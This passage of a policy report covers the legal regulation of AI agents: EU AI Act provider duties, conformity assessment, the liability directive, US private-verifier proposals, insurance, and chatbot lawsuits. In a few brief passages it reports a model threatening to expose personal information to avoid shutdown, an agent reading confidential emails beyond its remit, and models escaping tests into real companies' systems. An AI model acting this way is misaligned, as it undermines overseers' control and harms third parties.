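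Giving a bought agent new tools can therefore have very different results, depending on the tool:

| What the company does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| An employer connects the hiring agent to its interview calendar, as the instructions suggest | It remains a deployer |
| An employer adds a tool that searches applicants' social media, which the builder never assessed | It probably becomes the provider, through a substantial modification |
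| An employer connects a general office assistant to applicants' files and has it rank them | It becomes the provider, because it has changed the purpose |
| A recruitment agency sells the hiring agent under its own brand | It becomes a provider, though a contract can divide the duties differently |
| A retailer raises the refund agent's limit to $500 | It remains a deployer of an agent that is not high-risk |
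| A retailer has the refund agent judge which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments | It becomes the provider of a high-risk system |

Raising the refund limit is a material change, and a sensible retailer would test the agent again afterwards, but the change has no consequences under Article 25. Connecting the office assistant to the applicants' files could have such consequences, even though an employee could do it in a few minutes. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, published by AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, uses a similar example and advises teams to review an agent's classification whenever its purpose, data, tools or affected users change.

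An employer that becomes the provider needs information that only the original builder has. Before July 2026, the Act already required the builder to help, and the amendment made the duty more specific. The builder has to supply sufficient technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the employer access for testing. The builder is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a clause could have to meet all of a provider's duties without the builder's evidence.

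Builders of general-purpose agents therefore have a strong reason to rule out high-risk uses. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would classify a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes such uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions and contracts. A builder that advertised its office assistant as good at recruitment could not avoid the classification by forbidding recruitment in the terms of service. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, gives the same reading of the draft.

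Article 25(4) covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system. The builder of the hiring agent needs a written agreement with the model developer and the suppliers of tools and services it builds into the agent. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Since the July amendment, breaking these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

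Such an agreement could require the model developer to give notice before it changes the model, which would solve a problem that has come up at every level of the chain. It is doubtful that small builders will get useful terms, since most accept the developer's standard contract. The employer is not a party to the agreement, but it could ask the builder to promise in the sales contract to pass on any notice.

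It is also still unclear how large a change must be to count as substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and responsibility along the chain. Builders can reduce the uncertainty by listing in their assessment the tools that customers may add and testing the agent with each one.

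### Who checks the provider's work

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets the Act's requirements (Article 43). The provider of the hiring agent does this itself, so it tests, audits and certifies its own product. It checks its quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and enters the agent in an EU database. The CE mark therefore represents only the provider's own statement, although an employer might assume that an outsider has examined the agent.

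Outside checks are carried out by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has judged competent to assess products. Among the eight areas in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can need this check, and the provider may still assess its own system if it has fully applied official standards. Outside Annex III, an AI system that is part of a product follows the procedure for that product. If a medical device already needs a notified body's approval, an agent inside it would also have to satisfy that body. A manufacturer that can assess its own product under existing law would keep that option if it applies the right standards.

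Few agents are therefore likely to need an outside assessment. Lawmakers expected some to need one, since the July amendment includes a list of technologies that notified bodies must use when applying for designation, and one entry mentions "Agentic AI". A body that has only examined X-ray software should not be able to approve an agent merely because both are medical products.

The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the body the same reason to be lenient as any auditor. The amendment changes this for a small group of cases, where one company makes both the model and the system and the system needs an outside assessment. The AI Office is usually responsible for these cases. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the company pays. The Commission can withdraw the job from a body that does it badly. AIUC's customers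 and the companies in Singapore's sandbox have no comparable arrangement, since they or their suppliers decide whom to hire.

Self-assessment has some advantages. Builders know their agents well, and there may not be enough qualified notified bodies to examine every hiring product in Europe. A builder that signs a false declaration also risks a fine. But an authority will usually look only after something has gone wrong, and a rejected applicant may never suspect that the agent was at fault. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas (Article 43(6)). Hiring would be a reasonable place to start, because a tester like Asenion can measure bias with invented CVs, without access to the model.

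### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the areas in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for products. The July amendment, which took effect six days before the first of those dates, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and 2 August 2028 for products. Article 25 is in the same part of the law, so the duties to help new providers and sign written agreements are postponed too. The rules for model developers are already in force, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

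An agent already on sale when its deadline arrives does not have to meet the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly (Article 111(2)), although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This exception makes sense for a machine that stays the same for years, but it rewards agent builders who launch before December 2027 and then describe every later change as minor. A builder that replaces the model every few months could lose the exception quickly, but the amendment does not settle whether a new model is a significant change.

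The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay partly to late technical standards, along with late guidance and national authorities that were not ready. A provider that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers (Article 40). Without a standard, the provider of an agent that ranks job applicants must decide what "appropriate" accuracy means, and it won't know whether an authority agrees until one investigates. The provider of a facial recognition system must also use an outside assessor, called a notified body, if there are no standards, while the provider of the hiring agent assesses itself either way.

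### Where agents fit the law badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that lawmakers designed the Act for systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and an obvious division of work between companies. Agents often have none of these. One of their examples is a small vending business that Anthropic had its model Claude run. The agent improved a great deal in Anthropic's offices with better models and oversight, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

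Gardhouse and colleagues' main legal objection concerns the accuracy requirement in Article 15. Accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, and many of the tasks agents do have none. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for example, has to balance need, fairness and local policy, and reasonable people would disagree about its choices. Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness a better measure, though hard to achieve. They also point out that an agent can reach its goal by unacceptable means. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude threatened to reveal personal information to avoid being shut down.

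The hiring agent can still be tested, although the objection is right about accuracy. A tester can submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and require the same score, without knowing what the correct score is. The tester also has to check every action, as Zhao and colleagues did with their simulated payments company, because a score alone would not reveal that the agent had read confidential emails to reach it. Article 9 is broad enough to require such tests because it covers foreseeable risks to people's rights as well as wrong answers. But until standards or guidance spell this out, a builder could report a good accuracy figure and claim to have done enough.

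Human oversight is another weak point. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this requirement suits systems meant to work mostly without people. If the hiring agent rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, the employer's staff will not read all 900 CVs. They could read a random sample of 50, which would reveal a common fault but probably miss a rare one.

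The Act also divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. If OpenAI sold a hiring agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent. If another firm built the agent on OpenAI's model, the AI Office would supervise only the model, and a national authority would supervise the agent. Each might then wait for the other to find the cause of a failure. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that this division will slow regulators down, and that governments lack the money and expertise to examine agents at all.

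The Commission says the existing rules cover agents, although it calls its views "only preliminary". It has also invited bids from firms that could help it evaluate the safety and security of agents. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose directing oversight at the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. Their proposal resembles the case for testing the harness, and it would put more of the burden on builders. The hiring agent's builder also has other laws to consider. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Panai, Feliciano and colleagues (2026) list data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, among the laws that apply alongside the AI Act.

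### Are tests before release exempt?

The incidents in which models broke out of tests and into real companies' systems raised the question of whether the Act covers such tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the general exemption.

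A developer could argue that the exemption applies because its model was unreleased and the test was supposed to stay inside a sealed environment. The exception for real-world testing does not clearly defeat this argument, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental attack does not fit that definition. But the exemption ends once a model is on the market, so the argument also depends on whether each model was already on the market when its test went wrong.

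The Commission told MLex (2026), a legal news service, that it would judge each incident separately and that a company's internal use of a model might also count as placing it on the market. Recital 97, in the Act's introductory text, gives this some support. It excludes a developer's purely internal use only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. An attack on another company's database might affect those rights.

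Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption turned out to be broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argued that an agent acting in the real world cannot fall into a "regulatory black hole". The lawyer Barry Scannell doubts that the AI Office has enough power in any case, and says it can impose fines but cannot keep a model off the market. Article 93 does let the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine, but one that could afford the fine might still refuse.

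By early September 2026, the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

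On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, though the decision might slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research, punishable by fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

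If the Commission wins that argument, developers will have a legal duty to contain dangerous tests, for example by checking that the environment is sealed. They might respond by testing less, which would be a bad result. The Commission could make that less likely by penalising the failure to contain a model rather than the decision to test it. Testing the refund agent in a sealed copy of the shop remains exempt, and the Act has few rules for such an agent even when real customers are involved.

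### The Product Liability Directive

Fines under the AI Act go to public funds, not to people harmed by an agent. Compensation depends on other laws, including the new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into their national laws. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless.

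The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, and businesses cannot claim for their own losses. A customer whose refund never arrives therefore cannot claim under it, nor can an applicant who has only lost the chance of a job. A customer could claim if a photo-printing shop's agent, while cancelling an order, deleted the only copies of their family photographs.

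That customer could claim against the agent builder as the manufacturer. The model developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, unless it shows that the defect came from the builder's design of the agent. Tests that keep the model fixed and change the harness, like Huyut's, might help a court decide between them. A shop that substantially modifies the agent outside the builder's control takes on a manufacturer's liability, much as it can become a provider under Article 25. If several companies are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. None of them can use a contract term to avoid paying the customer.

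An attacker's hidden instruction (prompt injection) does not reduce the builder's liability either, if a defect in the agent let the attack succeed. Without this rule, a builder might blame the attacker, whom the customer will probably never find.

Test records help a defendant less here than in a negligence case, because even a careful builder is liable for a defective product. Neither a certificate such as AIUC-1 nor compliance with the AI Act is a defence, but compliance helps somewhat, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The hiring agent's builder could use signed test reports to show that it followed the rules. The photo shop's agent is not high-risk, so fewer such rules apply to it, and its builder can cite fewer in its defence.

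Good records may also show that a fault did not exist when the product went on sale. If the builder's tests show that the agent could not delete files, and the shop later gave it a tool that could, the records would support the builder. They would not protect the builder from a fault introduced by its own later update, since a manufacturer remains responsible for updates under its control.

A builder can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may remove this defence. The defence will rarely succeed if the defect is a weakness to a known kind of attack, and it would fail if the builder's own tester had reported the problem.

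The customer may get to see that report. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. This partly addresses the problem that worried Singapore's lawyers, that a victim could not prove which company was at fault. It also gives a builder reason to fix the flaws a stress test finds before selling the agent, because the builder may have to disclose a confidential report in court if the agent harms someone.

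## Proposals for licensed private verifiers in the United States

Under the EU's law, most builders of high-risk agents assess their own products. Several American proposals would give that job to government-licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs). In the usual version, the government sets the safety outcomes and licenses several IVOs, which work out how to test for those outcomes and compete for AI companies' business.

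### From regulatory markets to state laws

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, her version requires developers to buy oversight from private regulators, which the government licenses and holds to government safety standards. The policy writer Dean Ball argued for a variant he called "private governance", which he compared to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary scheme that offers participating companies "a trusted signal" and greater legal clarity. A voluntary scheme needs such a reward because a company that expects to fail can stay out.

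State senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, in 2025. The state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. As the bill was originally written, certification would have brought civil immunity for harm that the certified product caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury described the protection as an affirmative defence against certain claims, meaning that the company would have to raise it in court. If the refund agent had given a shopper's address to a stranger, the shopper might have lost a case against the certified builder however careless the builder had been.

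Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an IVO, and hiring one gives no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs, so companies may wait a year or more for the first IVO. A second law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

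The final law also drops the state's role in setting outcomes. In July 2026 the bill would still have created a seven-member commission to publish two levels of safety standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. The version Newsom signed has no commission, and working groups help identify standards, many of which other bodies will have written. California will therefore judge the competence of testers, much as Singapore does, and largely leave others to decide how safe an AI system should be.

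| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | What the verifier would examine | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, as introduced | Replaced before it passed | Models and applications | A certificate would have protected the developer from certain claims |
| California SB 813, as signed | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | An AI system or model, and the controls it needs to comply with state law | An audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case |
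| Connecticut SB 5 | Law; the pilot starts in July 2027 and ends in 2030 | AI systems, against safety benchmarks | An assessment can be evidence in some civil cases, but is no defence against the attorney general |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law since April 2026 | Nothing yet, because the state is studying the idea | None |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; not passed | How the largest developers manage catastrophic risks | No protection for developers; broad immunity for the verifier |

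Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The state can approve up to five IVOs, each under a written agreement on its scope and methods. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* lists protection against injury, property damage and breaches of privacy among their benchmarks. An IVO could test whether the refund agent reveals addresses, but it's less clear whether wrongly refusing a refund for a broken kettle would count as one of these harms. In Virginia, where the governor approved HB 797 in April, a state commission will study IVOs, according to AI Frontiers.

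SB 813 is the most relevant of these laws to the refund agent, because it covers AI systems "in operation" as well as models. From 2028 the retailer could hire an IVO to examine the agent in its own shop, with its own database and $100 limit. The retailer should read the contract carefully, because the law defines the audit as a check of internal controls, processes or systems. An IVO could therefore compare the payment tool's settings with the refund policy without trying to obtain a $140 refund.

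### What the FRONTIER Act would make developers do

The federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), resembles Hadfield's idea more closely because it is compulsory. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A developer would need a licensed IVO if, over three years, it had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Only a handful of companies are likely to meet both thresholds. Smaller developers that spent at least $1 billion would need an annual outside audit, though not from a licensed IVO.

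The IVO would examine how the company handles catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The examination would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells. The company would have to provide unredacted records and access to its staff, whereas today's evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI get only the access each company agrees to.

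The IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously at least every six months, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. If it concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. A developer that ignored such an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day.

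The bill's safety standard is much vaguer than its deadlines. A model's catastrophic risks are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh them. Two honest IVOs could disagree about whether faster medical research justifies a one-in-10,000 chance of a major cyberattack. Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department decides whether they are good enough for a licence. This leaves much of what is really a political decision to the IVOs.

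The refund agent's worst failure would fall far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe, so no IVO would examine the agent. Under the bill, states could still regulate how businesses use agents, but they could not enforce new requirements that developers undergo outside audits for catastrophic risk. This restriction would probably override Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits of large developers and passed the legislature in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and the governor had indicated that he would sign it.

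The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

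### Why use private verifiers at all

Governments have trouble hiring people who understand the newest models because AI companies can pay them more. A licensed IVO could offer competitive salaries without asking a legislature for a larger budget. Even a state that had the experts would have difficulty keeping its rules current. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, told California's legislators that technical requirements in a statute may be obsolete before they take effect. An IVO that learned of a new way to attack agents could start testing for it the next month.

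The state could also withdraw a licence without proving in court that the IVO caused any harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report serious faults in writing, but it might also tempt them to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves, which would make their reports harder to use.

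Licensing can also help create a profession that doesn't yet exist. Business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 told California's legislators that the market for AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". By July 2026, several bills had included compulsory AI audits, but California had enacted none of them. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and to what standard. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the new laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

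An article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by comparing AI with aircraft, drugs and company accounts, noting that Boeing does not decide by itself whether its planes may fly. But in the United States a government agency makes the final decision on aircraft and drugs, so those examples are better arguments for a regulator than for a private verifier. Company audits are the closest match, and the company being audited pays the auditor.

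### When the company picks its own auditor

AI Frontiers objects that, under these American schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. An IVO that fails a model may lose its customer to a more lenient competitor. Competition among IVOs is supposed to improve testing but could therefore weaken it, as competition among credit rating agencies weakened bond ratings before 2008. The danger is greater when there are few customers, because an IVO that got half its income from one developer would find it very hard to tell that developer to stop training a model.

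A liability shield gives developers a stronger incentive to look for a lenient independent verification organization (IVO). If a certificate saves a developer $100 million in expected lawsuit costs, the developer has a financial incentive of up to $100 million to find an IVO that will grant one. California removed much of this incentive when it dropped the shield, but it also removed the main reason for companies to volunteer for certification.

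SB 813 allows the company under assessment to pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act applies a similar rule to its annual audits and leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department. Such a rule prevents a company from directly rewarding a favourable report, but does not stop it from hiring someone else the next year.

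The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Many factories there had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution every year. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 factories for a different system, which ran for two years. Under this system, auditors were assigned to factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

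Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The true figure, based on repeat measurements, was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference was not simply due to the regulator finding more honest auditors.

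The researchers changed several things together, so the trial cannot show how much was due to random assignment and how much to the fee, the repeat measurements or the bonus. Still, the repeat measurements are the easiest part to copy. Suppose an IVO gains G from a false pass, because it keeps the client. A regulator repeats a share r of all assessments, a repeat exposes a false pass with probability d, and an IVO caught this way loses future income V. A false pass then costs the IVO more than it gains when

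r × d × V > G.

If an independent verification organisation (IVO) gains $1 million from a false pass and would lose a licence worth $20 million if caught, and a repeat assessment catches half of all false passes, the regulator has to repeat more than 10% of assessments to make false passes unprofitable. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but would not require it to check a regular sample. The bill has each developer hire its own IVO, so assigning IVOs at random would probably require amending it.

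A false pass would also be harder to catch in AI than in Gujarat. An engineer can check a factory's emissions with a second instrument in the chimney, but no instrument measures whether a model would help build a weapon or deceive its developer. Two competent IVOs might honestly reach different conclusions, so a dishonest one could defend a false pass as a difference of judgement. Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors, and very few organisations can assess a leading model. Checking an agent like the retailer's is much more like checking a factory, because a second tester can repeat 300 refund requests in a copy of the shop and compare the payments with the first tester's report. The Gujarat reforms may therefore suit ordinary agents better than the frontier models that most of the American debate is about.

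### Compulsory insurance instead of a licence

AI Frontiers proposes that the law should require developers to carry liability insurance, so a developer that could not get coverage could not operate legally. Like AIUC's founders, it reasons that an insurer that is too lenient loses its own money, while an IVO would risk only its licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

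There is a good reason for that immunity, since a small testing organisation could not survive a billion-dollar lawsuit and might otherwise refuse the work. But it also means that verifiers who wrongly declared a model safe would rarely pay the victims anything.

Insurers have little evidence to use when pricing the risk of catastrophe. If ten developers operated for five years without one, those 50 developer-years would, by the 3/n rule, still be consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 6% per developer. An insurer that needs to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk could not do so from claims. It would have to rely on tests of the model, which would require the same scarce experts an IVO needs.

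Every policy also has a maximum payout, and this weakens the insurer's interest in preventing the worst accidents. In an invented example, an accident would cause $50 billion of harm, but the policy pays at most $500 million. A safety measure lowers the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is

- for everyone together, 0.5% × $50 billion = $250 million a year;
- for the insurer, 0.5% × $500 million = $2.5 million a year.

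If the measure costs $10 million a year, society should want it, but the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it. Raising the compulsory minimum would help until insurers refused to sell the coverage. American law dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool for larger losses, and by limiting their liability beyond that. Congress could do the same for AI developers, though the public would then carry part of the risk of the largest disasters.

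The law would also have to specify what a policy must cover. Otherwise, a developer could comply by buying a cheap policy that excluded cyberattacks, failures of autonomous agents or anything else the insurer expected to be expensive. If the law banned these exclusions, some insurers would leave the market, and the rest would still face many claims at once whenever a popular model failed.

The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* accepts that shared failures and companies too poor to pay remain problems. To the concern that insured companies might become less careful because someone else pays, it responds that insurers can leave part of each loss with the company, charge for risk and supervise the company directly. It still expects insurance to improve incentives for developers with little money of their own. Without insurance, such a developer can lose no more than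 it owns, so if a $100 million accident would bankrupt it, a $10 billion accident would cost it no more.

Insurance should work better for agents than for rare catastrophes, because claims would be frequent enough for insurers to learn from them. If certified and uncertified customer-service agents leaked personal data at the same rate, insurers would notice within a few years and stop giving discounts for the certificate. A legislature could combine insurance with licensing by requiring the insurer to choose and pay the IVO. The insurer would want an accurate report because it would have to pay for covered losses, up to the limit of its policy.

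### Audits at four levels

An AI system can be called "verified" regardless of how thoroughly it was examined. To address this, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposes four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems over a limited period. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously and have enough access to detect attempts by the company to deceive them. The level measures how much confidence the audit can support, so a company could still fail an audit conducted at a high level.

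Audit levels would make it easier to compare audits that range from a few days with a finished model to months of work inside the company. A legislature could also require higher levels as models become more dangerous, without waiting until auditors have the access and methods that the highest level requires. The levels alone would not remove the conflict of interest, because the company could still choose its auditor at every level.

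The institute designed its levels for frontier developers, but the retailer could ask for similar ones. A report on the refund agent could state whether the tester saw only the agent's replies, also had the payment ledger and tool records, or could keep testing after every update.

### Amodei's compulsory tests and the charge of capture

In a June 2026 essay that the California Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modelled on the American aviation authority. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The authorities could then block or reverse the release of a model that was not safe enough. Anthropic's accompanying policy framework also proposes that governments fund evaluators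 or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. This resembles the central fund in Gujarat and goes further than SB 813 or the FRONTIER Act.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading labs, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

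Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Established companies can benefit from expensive rules if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Anthropic already has staff who prepare risk reports and work with evaluators, while a new competitor would have to hire people for this. Anthropic's ideas about testing would probably also influence the official tests, because few people outside the leading labs have done this work.

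But the proposed power to block training would first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. A compulsory wait would slow them too and might let rivals catch up. Lawmakers can also protect smaller companies by setting a high threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does for its IVOs. Sacks's objection is therefore a weak argument against compulsory testing in general, though it is a stronger warning about who writes the tests.

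A sensible licensing rule would require an IVO to have experience with frontier models, but at present organisations get that experience mainly by persuading a developer to give them access. If the first licences go only to organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI have already admitted, those companies will have had a large part in choosing their own verifiers before the law takes effect. Public money and guaranteed access for new evaluators would give the licensing authority a wider choice.

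## Court rulings and contracts: who pays when an agent does harm

A verifier's report can be evidence in a lawsuit, but it does not compensate anybody. If the refund agent gives a shopper's address to a stranger, the shopper has to rely on ordinary contract and negligence law, most of it much older than AI. The companies involved then use their contracts with each other to settle who pays. Two lawsuits, one Canadian and one American, are useful starting points, although neither concerned an agent that moved money.

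### Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. A chatbot there told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page with the correct policy.

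In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

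Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The fares and taxes listed in the decision add up to damages of $670.88, so Moffatt seems to have received $20 too little.

Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims decision, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never produced them. It also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers had no test records to consider when deciding whether the airline had taken reasonable care. Such records might not have helped Air Canada, because a tester who compared the chatbot's answers about each fare with the website would probably have found the contradiction in an afternoon.

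Moffatt's case applies easily to some of the refund agent's mistakes. If the agent tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a kettle when the policy allows 30, a court could treat the false statement as Rivers did. The customer doesn't need that argument when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, because the retailer still owes her the money under the sale contract or consumer law. If the agent sends her $90 to somebody else, the retailer still owes her $90 and has to try to recover the first payment from whoever received it.

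### Workday and the responsibility of a vendor

Air Canada was the deployer, but Derek Mobley's lawsuit tests whether a person can also hold the vendor responsible. Mobley applied for jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. After repeated rejections, he sued Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday was not the employer, so Mobley needed another legal basis for suing it. Three federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, meaning people or companies that act on its behalf. This legal term is unrelated to AI agents. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) cites these definitions in connection with Mobley's latest complaint. According to the law firm Seyfarth, on 12 July 2024 the court dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley pursue the claim that it was the employers'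 agent.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective action on the age claim, which lets other rejected applicants aged 40 or over join. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reported that Mobley's request to represent a wider class was still pending.

In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to sue over disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view. HR Dive reports that the district court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2017, and that Workday thought a later Supreme Court decision had undermined that conclusion. The court refused to dismiss the claims. Mobley filed a third amended complaint on 27 March, and in June the court also let disability claims proceed. According to the law firm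 FMG Law, Mobley alleges that the software may use clues such as gaps in employment, which can reflect an illness.

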